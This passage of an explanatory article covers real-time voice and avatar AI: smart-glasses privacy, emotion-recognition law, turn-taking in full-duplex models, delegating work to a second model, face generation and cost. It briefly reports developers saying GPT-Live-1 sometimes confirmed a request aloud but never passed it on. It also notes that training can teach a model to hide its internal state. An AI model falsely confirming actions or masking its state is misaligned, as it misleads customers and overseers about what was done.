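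A sound would alert people who are looking elsewhere, and 71.7% of the bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey favoured one, but Meta considers it impractical to make a shutter sound audible at a distance. Swierczynski (2026) argues in *Meta glasses' privacy protections neglect those being watched* that Meta's protections give control to wearers and leave everyone else to watch for a flashing light. He adds that even bystanders who see the light may feel rude asking the wearer to stop. Another option is a physical shutter, which participants in a study by Koelle and colleagues strongly preferred to lights because they could see that something covered the lens (cited in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, 2025). A closed shutter would also stop the AI from using the camera, though wearers would have to open it whenever they wanted to ask about something in view, such as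 a menu.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This excludes systems that infer anger from a transcript alone. It also excludes systems that detect only pain or tiredness, which the Act treats as physical states. The ban also doesn't cover customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its callers' emotions that way.

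However, the insurer would have to tell the customer. From August 2, 2026, the Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition where it is legal to inform the people exposed to it. This is separate from the duty to disclose that a speaker is an AI. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which adds duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

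The United States has no comparable federal ban on emotion recognition. The strongest state law on biometrics is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Since an amendment in August 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company, rather than once per scan. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The Illinois law regulates the collection of voiceprints and face scans, not the inference of moods, so it may not apply to software that judges irritation from pitch without making a voiceprint.

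Federal law generally lets people record the sound of a conversation they take part in, but about a dozen states, including California and Florida, require everyone's consent if the conversation is private. Under federal law, the tourist could therefore usually record the friend's remarks without asking. In California, perhaps not, depending on whether the friend could reasonably expect the conversation to be private. These laws mostly don't apply to silent pictures of strangers in a café.

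Courts may soon have to decide how much protection bystanders get. Biometric Update reports that at the end of August 2026, the plaintiffs in a federal class action against Meta in California added people who had neither bought nor worn Meta's glasses but whom the glasses had allegedly recorded. Meta disputes the allegations. The same month, Norway's government announced that it wants stricter rules for smart glasses, which could include a ban on using facial recognition to identify people in public.

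### Accessibility and distress

Rich sensing can help people a great deal, most clearly in accessibility. In an example from Meta's policy paper, someone with a visual impairment asks their glasses where in a room they put their keys. A model that responds to gestures could also help people who find it hard to speak. In these cases, the person who gives up some privacy is mostly the one who benefits, and they choose when to ask. The system can delete the picture once it has found the keys.

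Spotting distress is a more difficult case. A voice assistant that detected signs of depression could reach people who would never fill in a questionnaire. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (Alexa Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that analyses about 25 seconds of speech. The program flagged 71% of the people whose questionnaire scores indicated moderate to severe depression, and cleared about 74% of the others.

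If 100 of 1,000 callers are depressed, a program with those rates would flag 71 of them and miss 29. It would also flag 234 of the 900 who aren't depressed, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. If the system responds to a flag by asking how the caller is doing, the 234 people flagged by mistake lose a few seconds, and some of the 71 who are depressed may get help. If it records "possible depression" on an insurance file, the 234 have a false health record that they may never learn about, and the 71 have a true one that they didn't agree to.

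## How the system decides when to speak

A voice system also has to infer within a fraction of a second whether a person has finished speaking. Suppose the insurance customer says, "I'd like to claim for the laptop and", thinks for a second, and adds, "the phone." A human clerk would normally wait during the pause, but whether the animated agent does depends largely on its design.

### How people take turns

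*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) measured how quickly people answer yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, and the averages for single languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. An answer that starts before the question ends counts as a negative gap, which lowers the averages. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

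People reply too quickly to be waiting for silence. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, since some consonants contain silences nearly that long. Choosing between two prepared answers takes about 350 more, for a total of 550 milliseconds, yet 70% to 82% of replies come within 500. Preparing a single new word takes over 600. Levinson and Torreira conclude that people predict how a sentence will end and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking.

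Even for a listener with time to wait, silence would be a poor guide to whether a speaker has finished. When one person pauses and then continues, the pause is on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the gap between two speakers, so a longer silence doesn't mean that the turn is over. In the customer's sentence, the word "and" is a much better clue. Customs about silence also differ. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half of the silences in recorded conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, lasted more than 0.9 seconds.

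Answering late is also a problem, because people tend to take a gap of 600 milliseconds or more as a sign that an unwelcome answer is coming. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and answers his own question with "Probably not." Customers may interpret a machine's delay as reluctance in the same way.

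People also talk at the same time, though estimates of how much vary. Levinson and Torreira find that overlaps take up less than 5% of speech, while *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) cites 10% to 20%. Some overlaps are backchannels such as "mm hm", which speakers don't take as an attempt to interrupt. A voice system should therefore keep talking when the user says "mm hm" and stop when the user says "wait".

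### The cascaded system

A cascaded system commonly starts with a voice activity detector, a small program that labels each moment of sound as speech or not. The detector marks the turn as over after a set amount of silence, and the language model starts its reply only then.

If the detector waits half a second, the customer's one-second pause ends the turn. The language model receives "I'd like to claim for the laptop and" and replies about the laptop, probably just as the customer says "the phone". The developer could lengthen the wait to 1.1 seconds, which would let the customer finish this sentence but would delay every reply by at least that long, even the reply to a plain "yes".

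The waiting time is only the first part of the delay. kv.by's *Mistral AI представила Voxtral 3* reports that a live transcription model from the French company Mistral has a delay of under 500 milliseconds. The delay budget below combines that figure with three assumed ones.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for enough silence | 500 ms | assumed setting |
| Finishing the transcript | up to 500 ms | Mistral's model |
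| Writing the first phrase of the reply | 300 ms | assumed |
| Producing the first sound | 200 ms | assumed |
| Total, one stage after another | up to 1,500 ms | |

Developers can run some of these stages at the same time. If the transcriber catches up during the silence, the total falls to 1,000 milliseconds. Mistral's model also predicts when a turn will end, which could cut the wait further and might keep the system from replying when someone pauses after "and". The other two stages still have to follow, and together they take longer than the usual human gap. In 2024, Défossez and colleagues put the typical delay of such systems at several seconds.

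Cascades still have one clear advantage, control over the wording. LiveKit, a company whose software connects voice models to apps, warns developers that GPT-Live can't speak a script word for word and recommends a cascade where exact wording matters. An insurer that has to read out a legal notice might therefore accept a cascade's slower reply.

### The speech model that waits for silence

A speech-native model such as GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, needs no transcript, but a separate detector still decides when it may start. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains why OpenAI gave up this arrangement. If the detector guesses too early, it cuts the user off, and if too late, the reply feels sluggish. The much larger model can't begin until the detector has decided.

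The detector may again close the turn after the "and" in the customer's sentence. The speech model now receives the actual sound, and the last word may sound unfinished. That could help the model predict that more is coming, so it might reply with a short "And?" instead of opening a claim. But it still has to reply, because the detector has already given it the turn. OpenAI says background noise can cause the same mistake.

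The model also takes in nothing new while it is speaking, unless the detector interrupts it. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates a related limit with a user who asks a system to count push-ups on camera. The system might say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because it is waiting for a sound that triggers its next turn.

### Moshi and continuous listening

A full-duplex model has no detector to give it the turn. Kyutai's Moshi was the first to work in real time with a large language model inside. At each of its 80-millisecond steps, it receives eight sound tokens from the user and produces eight of its own, plus one text token for the words it is speaking. That makes 17 parallel streams of tokens:

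2 × 8 + 1 = 17

The user's stream and Moshi's stream both continue throughout the conversation. When Moshi is quiet, it still produces tokens, which turn into near-silence, and its text stream fills with a padding token that means "no new word yet". In ordinary English conversation, about 65% of the text tokens are padding.

Deciding when to speak is thus part of predicting the next token. At each step, the model computes the relative probabilities of a new word and more padding, given everything both sides have said and every silence so far. After "the laptop and", a well-trained model should give padding a high probability. Défossez and colleagues note that a developer can also force the marker that ends the padding, which makes Moshi start talking at once.

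The model learned this timing from examples. Kyutai first trained it on seven million hours of audio in which all the speakers shared one stream. The researchers then used software to separate one speaker from the rest, but the resulting conversations contained no overlaps, and anyone who wasn't talking was perfectly silent. For real overlaps they used Fisher, 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each caller's side stored separately. In later training, they also added faint, delayed copies of Moshi's voice to the user's side so that Moshi would cope with its own echo in the microphone.

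Moshi learned to backchannel partly from scripted conversations. Kyutai had a language model write dialogues between Moshi and a user, with instructions such as "Use a lot of backchanneling", and turned them into more than 20,000 hours of synthetic speech. When Moshi says "mm hm", it produces a few word and sound tokens that its training makes likely at that point, without a separate step that checks whether it has understood.

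Moshi's delay was 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice, close to the human average. But in a presentation, Kyutai listed its remaining problems as replying too quickly, staying silent and missing the point. A fast model can still interrupt the customer after "and" if its prediction is wrong.

### Thinking Machines Lab's 200-millisecond turns

In May 2026 Thinking Machines Lab presented TML-Interaction-Small, a full-duplex model with 276 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time. Moshi's main part has about seven billion. TML-Interaction-Small alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output, and all of these chunks go into one sequence, in order.

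The customer's one-second pause takes up five chunks. The sequence first contains "the laptop and" followed by one chunk of silence, then two, then three, and the model can output silence after each one. If the customer says "wait" while the agent is talking, that word enters the sequence between two pieces of the agent's speech. The model can then stop in the next chunk, or keep going if the remark was meant for someone else in the room.

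Because every chunk has the same length, the number of chunks also measures elapsed time, so a user can ask the model to give a breathing cue every four seconds, which is every 20 chunks. Turn-based systems can't time this accurately because they don't record the silence between turns.

Thinking Machines Lab reports that, on what it calls FD-bench, TML-Interaction-Small started its reply 0.40 seconds after the user's turn ended, compared with 1.18 seconds for GPT-realtime-2.0 at minimal reasoning. On version 1.5 of the test, it scored 77.8 for handling interruptions, compared with 46.8 for GPT-realtime-2.0. This version uses recorded speech to test how a model reacts when the user interrupts, gives a backchannel or talks to someone else, and when other people speak in the background, so a model that stopped at every sound would get only the interruptions right.

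Full-Duplex-Bench 1.5, by Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues, can be confused with FD-Bench, a different test by Yizhou Peng and colleagues. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), a newer test, cites both. Full-Duplex-Bench 1.5 uses recorded users, who can't repeat a question or give up when the model talks over them, so it tests the first reaction but not how the two sides recover from a mistake.

Other systems have since caught up on speed. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, published on December 2, gives a delay of 0.39 seconds, down from over a second in the previous generation. Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis* reports 0.47 seconds for the larger of two ElevenLabs models. The companies may not measure the delay in the same way, so small differences between these figures mean little. A short delay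 also doesn't help if the system starts speaking before the user has finished.

### How GPT-Live handles turns

GPT-Live chooses many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its architecture at launch, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out, so it isn't clear whether GPT-Live works in fixed chunks like the other two models. In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, human raters preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time.

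The language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Learners often stop mid-sentence to search for a word, which makes their pauses harder to handle than the insurance customer's. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. Both results come from companies with an interest in the product, but they are the kind of improvement the design should make easier.

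Full-duplex speech can overlap, but ChatGPT's screen and parts of OpenAI's safety systems still need separate messages, so a server has to divide the speech into turns afterward. Uberti and Malkani explain that the words of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more sound arrives. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant doesn't necessarily get its own message, so someone reading the transcript later may not see that the agent was making encouraging noises while the customer described the claim.

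### Handing work to a second model

A model that has to produce sound every fraction of a second can't stop for a minute to read an insurance policy. Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI both have the model hand such work to a second model while it keeps talking.

Suppose the customer now asks, "Is it covered?" TML-Interaction-Small sends the full conversation to a second model, because the question alone doesn't show that "it" means the phone. The second model returns its results piece by piece, and TML-Interaction-Small mentions them when they fit what the customer is doing. If the customer is reading out a serial number, it can wait a few seconds before giving the answer.

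When a ChatGPT call begins, an OpenAI server opens a session with the second model and has it process the conversation so far. The session stays open for the rest of the call, which shortens the wait when GPT-Live delegates a question. Speech travels on a separate path, so a slow database delays the answer that depends on it but doesn't make the voice stutter. Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model can't cover up an arbitrarily long wait.

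According to LiveKit's documentation, developers who build their own agents write two sets of instructions. The voice model's set describes the persona, which questions to delegate and what to say in the meantime. The second model's set explains how to do the work. The second model also chooses the tools, which the voice model can't see.

Developers can replace OpenAI's second model with their own program. In that case, GPT-Live's request contains an identification number and no description of the task. The program has to work out from the transcript what the customer wants, so a doubtful tone that the voice model could hear may be lost again.

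The program can return its result as a "commentary", which GPT-Live paraphrases aloud right away, or as a "thinking" note, which GPT-Live doesn't mention unless it becomes relevant. For example, a program might send the commentary "The phone is covered, with a $100 deductible" and the thinking note "The caller has made two claims this year." Several commentaries in a row can serve as progress reports. Because the customer hears a paraphrase of each commentary, the voice model could leave out the deductible.

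While the customer waits, the agent can acknowledge the question, give updates or stay quiet, depending on the developer's instructions. Gemini 4 Live similarly acknowledges a request at once and uses its tools in parallel. An acknowledgement makes the wait less awkward, but it can be false. Some developers have reported that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud but never passed it on, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. A customer could hang up believing a claim was under way when no program had received it. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1.1, which developers got in November, completes tasks more consistently, but it hasn't published test results for that version.

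Delegation makes the system much more capable. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 with its strongest background setting answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. The voice model has few tools of its own and can't run code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), so most of the gain probably comes from the second model.

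After an interruption, the model's context can include words the customer never heard. LiveKit explains that a developer's app can stop playing GPT-Live's voice, but the model keeps generating speech until it stops by itself. Its context then includes the whole reply, and the developer can't delete the unheard part. If the customer cut the agent off just before the words "with a $100 deductible", the agent may later refer to the deductible as if the customer had heard about it.

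### Long calls and poor connections

A full-duplex model's context also fills up while nobody is speaking. Moshi could hold 3,000 steps, or four minutes at 12.5 steps per second. TML-Interaction-Small receives 18,000 chunks of input in an hour, and Thinking Machines Lab says very long sessions still need careful management.

OpenAI compacts the conversation, replacing the full context with a shorter one. This takes time, so a second copy of the voice model loads the shorter context while the first keeps talking, and the system switches to the second copy when it is ready. The customer shouldn't notice the switch, but the shorter context can lack details from earlier in the call.

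The limits are stricter when an app has to start a new session, for instance to transfer the customer to an agent with a different persona. LiveKit states that the new session accepts at most 128 messages and 8,192 tokens of earlier conversation, and that the oldest messages are dropped first. If the customer began a long call with "Don't submit anything until I've checked it", that instruction may be among the first to be lost. To preserve it, a developer would have to store it outside the conversation.

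Continuous listening also costs money. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live's voice model, even when nobody is talking. In November it added a standby mode that costs two cents a minute. This mode stops the model after 5 to 60 seconds of inactivity and restarts it when someone speaks. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say how long the restart takes, and the first reply after a long silence may be slower than the rest.

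Poor connections affect timing more directly. Thinking Machines Lab says its system gets significantly worse without a good connection, and the lab hopes to train the model to tolerate late data. When sound arrives late in OpenAI's system, the software stretches the sound it already has to avoid a gap, then plays the late sound slightly faster to catch up. This keeps the speech smooth, but the words still arrive late. On a bad connection, a customer who says "wait" may hear the agent carry on for a moment, even if the model stops as soon as the word reaches it.

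## How the voice and the moving face are produced

Suppose the insurance agent is about to tell the customer, "I'm sorry, the phone isn't covered." Those words don't determine how fast the agent speaks, what accent it uses, how sorry it sounds or whether it smiles. Different parts of the system may control each of these.

### From tokens to sound

A cascaded system writes its reply as text before speaking it. A text-to-speech program spells out figures and abbreviations, so that "$100" becomes "one hundred dollars", and works out the pronunciation. For several years, a neural network usually then predicted a mel spectrogram, and a second network, called a vocoder, turned it into a waveform. Jonathan Shen and colleagues at Google described one such system, Tacotron 2, in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2018). Listeners rated its readings of single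 sentences 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the 4.58 they gave professional recordings.

Many newer systems predict audio tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Kyutai's Moshi uses eight tokens for each 80-millisecond step. One mainly encodes which speech sounds the voice is making, and the other seven encode the sound in detail. The first of the seven identifies the closest match in a catalogue, and each later token uses another catalogue to correct the error that remains. For example, a system might have to encode the number 7.3. If the first catalogue contains 0, 5 and 10, the closest match is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second contains the whole numbers from −2 to 2, the closest match is 2, which leaves 0.3 for the third. In Moshi, the catalogue entries are long lists of numbers rather than single numbers.

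Each of Moshi's catalogues has 2,048 entries, so choosing one takes 11 bits, and a second of speech takes

12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits

Each second of the finished waveform contains 24,000 measurements of 16 bits each, or 384,000 bits. A decoder produces this waveform from tokens, which hold far less data. Engineers train the decoder and encoder together to compress and rebuild real recordings until the copies sound like the originals. Moshi's decoder turns every eight tokens into 1,920 measurements, supplying much of the fine detail from what it learned in training.

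A speech-native model produces audio tokens itself. ADK Labs, in a Korean guide to building agents with Google's software, contrasts this with a "half-cascade", which takes in sound but writes text for a speech program to read aloud. A half-cascade can detect that a customer is upset, but its voice will reflect that only if the model sends an instruction about tone along with the words.

### Pace, accent and emotion

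Developers can control a voice by adjusting numbers. FastSpeech 2, a 2020 system from Yi Ren and colleagues, predicts the duration, pitch and loudness of each sound in a sentence. Multiplying every duration by 1.25 makes the agent take a quarter longer to say the sentence.

Written directions are an easier way to control how a voice sounds. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* describes a model that takes in text and returns only sound. The text can include stage directions as well as the words to speak, so a developer can ask for a slow, apologetic delivery in a Scottish accent.

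A recording can also set the tone. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), Chengyi Wang and colleagues at Microsoft showed that their system could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. It could also keep the emotion in the sample and the acoustics of the room. If an insurer uploads a cheerful sample, the system may therefore read its refusals in a cheerful voice too.

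A live system can take its tone from the person speaking. Google Cloud lists "affective dialog" as a feature of Gemini Live, meaning that the model adapts its style and tone to the user's. Google DeepMind says that Google's live translation model preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. If the speaker is angry, the anger in the synthetic voice comes from them.

### From a photograph to a talking face

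The usual face layer starts with a reference image and a stream of sound. One network turns the image into numbers that describe the person's appearance, such as the shape of the face, the hair and the lighting. Another turns each short stretch of sound into numbers related to the mouth. The sounds *p*, *b* and *m* need closed lips, for example, and "oo" needs rounded ones. A generator combines the two sets of numbers and draws the frames, each lasting 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second.

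For a drawn character, the software can instead move sliders on a 3D model, such as "jaw open" or "left lip corner up", and an ordinary graphics engine draws the result. Animators call these sliders blendshapes, and they call the mouth shape for a sound a viseme. A voice service may not supply data for either. Before Live Avatar existed, Mehedi_Hasan_Shihab asked about this in a Google developer forum thread, *How to add a real-time AI avatar (with lip-sync)*, and was told that the live service sent sound and text but no viseme or blendshape data. The face software had to work out the mouth shapes from the sound.

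Lips move ahead of the voice. People round their lips for the "oo" in "soon" while still saying the *s*. A face generator therefore does better if it receives a little of the upcoming sound, and the system has to hold back the voice until the matching frames are ready. To keep the wait short, the generator works in short chunks, so one can play while it draws the next.

*Wan-Streamer v0.1* (Huang, Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the speeds that developers report for such faces. Microsoft's VASA-1 draws 40 frames per second after an initial delay of 170 milliseconds. AvatarForcing, by Cui and colleagues, needs 34 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for smooth video at 29 frames per second, but its picture trails the incoming sound by 0.51 seconds. These figures leave out the time another model needs to write the reply and speak it.

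### Keeping the same face, and keeping it in step

Each chunk continues from the previous one so that the head doesn't jump, but this also carries mistakes forward. If the generator draws the jaw slightly too wide in one chunk, the next chunk starts from the wider jaw. At 160 milliseconds per chunk, the generator produces 375 chunks a minute, so these errors can add up, and after a long call the avatar could look like a different person.

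One remedy is to keep going back to the original picture. *X-Streamer* (Xie, Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines this with other measures and reports video chats that stay consistent for hours. Another is to change the training, because a generator normally learns by continuing real video but in use has to continue its own flawed output. The Wan-Streamer team had their model generate many chunks in a row and trained it on that output, with a stronger model as the teacher.

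A photograph also lacks details that the generator has to fill in. If the person's lips are closed, it has to generate the teeth, and they may look different after the next pause. Developers who use LiveAvatar can supply either footage or a single image. The service learns the person's expressions and mannerisms from footage, but generates them if it has only an image. An avatar made from an image can therefore look exactly like an employee but smile in a way the employee never does.

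Sound and picture can also drift out of sync on the way to the user because, as LiveAvatar warns, they travel on separate tracks. A connector described in LiveAvatar's documentation queues the frames in a buffer and releases them in step with the sound. At 25 frames per second, a 0.4-second buffer holds up to ten frames. A larger buffer can compensate for a less regular connection but adds delay.

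Viewers notice when sound and picture are even slightly out of sync. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.1359 puts the threshold at about 45 milliseconds if the sound comes early and 125 if it comes late, or about one and three frames at 25 frames per second. People probably tolerate late sound better because sound travels more slowly than light, so they are used to hearing distant events after seeing them.

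### Generating speech and video together

Alibaba's Wan-Streamer generates the voice and face together, rather than adding a face to a finished voice. A single model takes in the user's text, sound and video and produces the agent's text, sound and video in units of 160 milliseconds, or four frames. The text consists of ordinary tokens, while the sound and video are latents, compressed lists of numbers that decoders turn into a waveform and frames.

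The model generates these latents by a method called flow matching. In training, the program takes the correct latent *z*₀ from a real recording and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is the clean latent, and at τ = 1 it is pure noise. The model learns to predict the direction from the clean latent to the noise, which is *ε* − *z*₀. Suppose the clean value is 2 and the noise is −1. The halfway mixture is 0.5, the direction is −3, and going back half the distance gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the clean value. To generate something new, the model starts from noise and moves back in several small steps, because its predictions are only estimates.

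Wan-Streamer generates sound and video at the same time, and each prediction takes both into account. The face and the voice can therefore influence each other, whereas an audio-driven generator can't affect a voice that another model has already produced. Wan-Streamer also keeps generating video while the user talks, so its avatar can nod or shift its gaze, which the speech-driven avatars in Mazumdar and colleagues' test couldn't do.

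The model takes about 200 milliseconds to respond. The team assumes another 350 milliseconds for the network, for a total of 550. This count starts when a full unit of the user's speech has arrived, so the response to a word at the beginning of a unit can take up to 160 milliseconds longer.

The original version of Wan-Streamer produced a picture of only 192 by 336 pixels. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (Huang, Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 640 by 368, 3.65 times as many pixels, at 25 frames per second. It did so without adding to the delay, by dividing the picture among several graphics processors. The sound didn't need dividing because it contains far less data. In 160 milliseconds there are 3,840 sound measurements, at 24,000 a second, while the four frames shown in that time contain 2.8 million colour values.

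The evidence for the speed is better than the evidence for the quality. The team judged the larger image by looking at generated conversations, and reports no ratings from other viewers and no lip-sync score. The parts of a joint model are also harder to replace separately. An insurer that uses LiveAvatar with Gemini can replace the face and keep Gemini, but in Wan-Streamer the face and the model are the same network.

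### Google's Live Avatar and what a minute costs

Google's Live Avatar, on sale to businesses since September 24, 2026, combines real-time video generation with speech models (McNeal, 2026, *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human*). *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) calls the result "near real-time". Google Cloud's documentation describes an icon that "synchronizes with the speech responses" and lists sound and video as separate outputs. That would fit a system that generates the voice first and then animates the face to match, but it doesn't rule out generating both together.

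A business can pick a ready-made character or, with Google's approval, have one made from a single good photograph and a voice sample, according to SMARTmania. Google promises that the avatar can switch among 97 languages mid-conversation and adapt its lips and expression without distorting the face. Google's documentation lists only 24 languages, and SMARTmania couldn't determine whether that list was out of date. Cox Automotive, one of the first customers, has built a shopping assistant for its car-sales site Autotrader.

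Google Cloud's price list confirms the rate that SMARTmania reported, about 37 cents for each minute the avatar talks. Google bills each second of talking as 6,192 tokens, at a dollar per million tokens, so an hour of uninterrupted talking costs $22.29. Google counts a still image as 258 tokens, and 6,192 is exactly 24 times that, so the price is probably based on 24 frames per second.

Google counts speech as 25 tokens per second and charges $12 per million tokens, so a minute of voice costs 1.8 cents. Adding the face makes the agent's speech about twenty times as expensive.

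The customer's camera can add substantially to the cost of a call, because Google charges again at every turn for everything still in the model's context. In a five-minute call with ten equal turns and one camera picture per second, the 300 pictures would cost 8 cents if Google billed each one once, but 43 cents if they all stayed in the context. The avatar's face would cost 93 cents if it talked for half of the call.

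### Who chooses the smile

The agent now tells the customer that the phone isn't covered. Whether it smiles while doing so depends on how the face works.

A developer can write a rule that decides the agent's expression in advance. The software might show a concerned face whenever a claim fails, much as Kismet's software set the eyebrows from a few stored values. VASA-1 has similar controls for setting the direction of the gaze and shifting the emotion of the whole performance. A developer who wants a friendlier agent can turn up the happiness without changing the language model.

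The expression of an audio-driven face depends largely on the voice, because the generator has learned from video which faces tend to go with which sounds. It doesn't need to process the meaning of the words. If an insurer has chosen a bright, upbeat voice, the face may smile while delivering a refusal, because people who sound like that are often smiling.

A language model can also write the expression down. *Video = World + Event Stream* (Huang, Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest Wan-Streamer, in which the model's text contains stage directions in parentheses, such as "(frowning slightly) What did you say?" The words outside the parentheses become speech, and the directions become movement. The directions can be anything the model can put into words, including picking up a mug and glancing at the window. This makes the choice of expression unusually easy to inspect, because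 an engineer who keeps the text can see that the model's text included a frown, though not why. The developer also influences the choice by giving the model a description of the character's appearance, personality and voice before the conversation starts.

The first two versions of Wan-Streamer used no written directions. The same computation produced the expression and the voice, and the model had learned the expression from recordings of how people look and sound in conversation. Training still rewarded a face that suited the moment. In X-Streamer, the part that draws the face receives the hidden states of the part that composes the speech, but its developers built it to make a convincing video, not to display those states.

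In most of these designs, then, a smile is a decision about how to render the reply. It may come from a developer, a voice actor's sample or a line of text, and it can be changed without changing how the system handled the claim. SMARTmania jokes that Google is selling companies a smile that won't fade at the hundredth question about an order. A human clerk's smile probably would fade, and the customer could learn something from that.

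### Realism and the uncanny valley

A more realistic face isn't always more pleasant. Masahiro Mori, a roboticist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed in his essay *The Uncanny Valley* (1970) that people feel more affinity for a robot the more human it looks, until it looks almost human. Affinity then drops sharply and recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. Mori thought that movement made the drop deeper. A prosthetic hand could look real and then feel cold and limp in a handshake, and a robot's smile turned creepy if it formed at half the normal speed. He based his proposal on intuition and examples, without measurements.

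Later experiments support parts of this. Maya Mathur and David Reichling collected pictures of 80 real robot faces for *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (2016) and had people rate them. As Mori had predicted, likability rose, fell, and rose again as the faces looked more human. The dip also appeared, in some form, when participants decided how much money to entrust to each robot in a game.

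Other studies found no uncanny valley. *A Review of Empirical Evidence on Different Uncanny Valley Hypotheses* (2015), by Jari Kätsyri and colleagues, found that people often simply liked more realistic characters better. It found stronger support for a narrower idea, that people dislike mismatched features. In 2007, for instance, Jun'ichiro Seyama and Ruth Nagayama blended artificial faces into photographs of real ones and got a clear dip only when the faces had abnormal features, such as oversized eyes. Wade Mitchell and colleagues found in 2011 that a robot with a human voice and a human with a synthetic voice were both eerier than the matched pairs.

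It is useful to think of talking avatars in terms of mismatch between how a face looks and how it moves, because a realistic still picture is no longer the difficult part. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, people trying to tell computer-generated portraits from photographs were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Angela Tinwell and colleagues found in 2011 that virtual characters seemed more uncanny when the upper face didn't move properly. Audio-driven generators risk this problem because lip movement is much easier to predict from sound than forehead movement. A photorealistic face that is delayed or freezes while the customer is talking could also seem uncanny.

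This is one reason to choose a cartoon. Viewers have no exact idea of how a cartoon's cheeks should move, so they may forgive errors that would look wrong on a person. Mori advised designers to aim for only a moderate likeness. In *Render Me Real?* (2012), Rachel McDonnell and colleagues showed people the same animated characters in styles from cartoon to realistic, and they found the characters least appealing when they looked neither very abstract nor very realistic. Companies seem to be using both styles. Meta's AI chief chose the fluffy dog, and Google (2026) offers realistic and 3D cartoon avatars in both Live Avatar and its video editor, Vids.

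A cartoon dog with a fully human voice is also a mismatch, but audiences have enjoyed talking animals in films for about a century. So what people expect of a character probably matters as much as how well its parts match.

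## Whether a face or voice can show the system's internal state

Suppose the insurer's animated agent frowns slightly as it says, "I'm sorry, the phone isn't covered." If a human clerk did this, the customer might guess that the clerk doubted the decision and ask for a second look. An avatar's frown gives the customer information about the decision only if whatever produced the decision inside the system also affects the frown.

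### What a faithful display requires

A faithful display is an outward sign that changes when, and only when, the internal state it represents changes. The battery icon on a phone comes close. It shrinks as the charge falls and stays the same when the charge does, so the owner can tell when the phone will soon switch off.

A face can work like the battery icon only if it depends on a state that drives the system's behaviour. An accurate readout of a number that affects nothing else would be useless as a warning. The developer also must not have trained the system to hide the state. Rewarding a model for seeming calm may produce a calm face without changing the state behind it. Viewers also have to read the sign correctly. A frown that reliably means "low confidence" won't help a customer who takes it for disapproval.

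Engineers can test whether a system's face or voice shows its internal state. They change the state and check whether the face or voice changes with it, then hold the state fixed, change other things and check whether the face or voice stays the same.

### Thinking gestures and listening animations

The simplest signs show whether the system is listening or busy. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (2026) describes Kim, a robot head that plays a "listening" animation while its microphone is on. The animation shows the microphone's state accurately, which is fairly useful, but it would look the same if Kim's speech recogniser were getting every word wrong.

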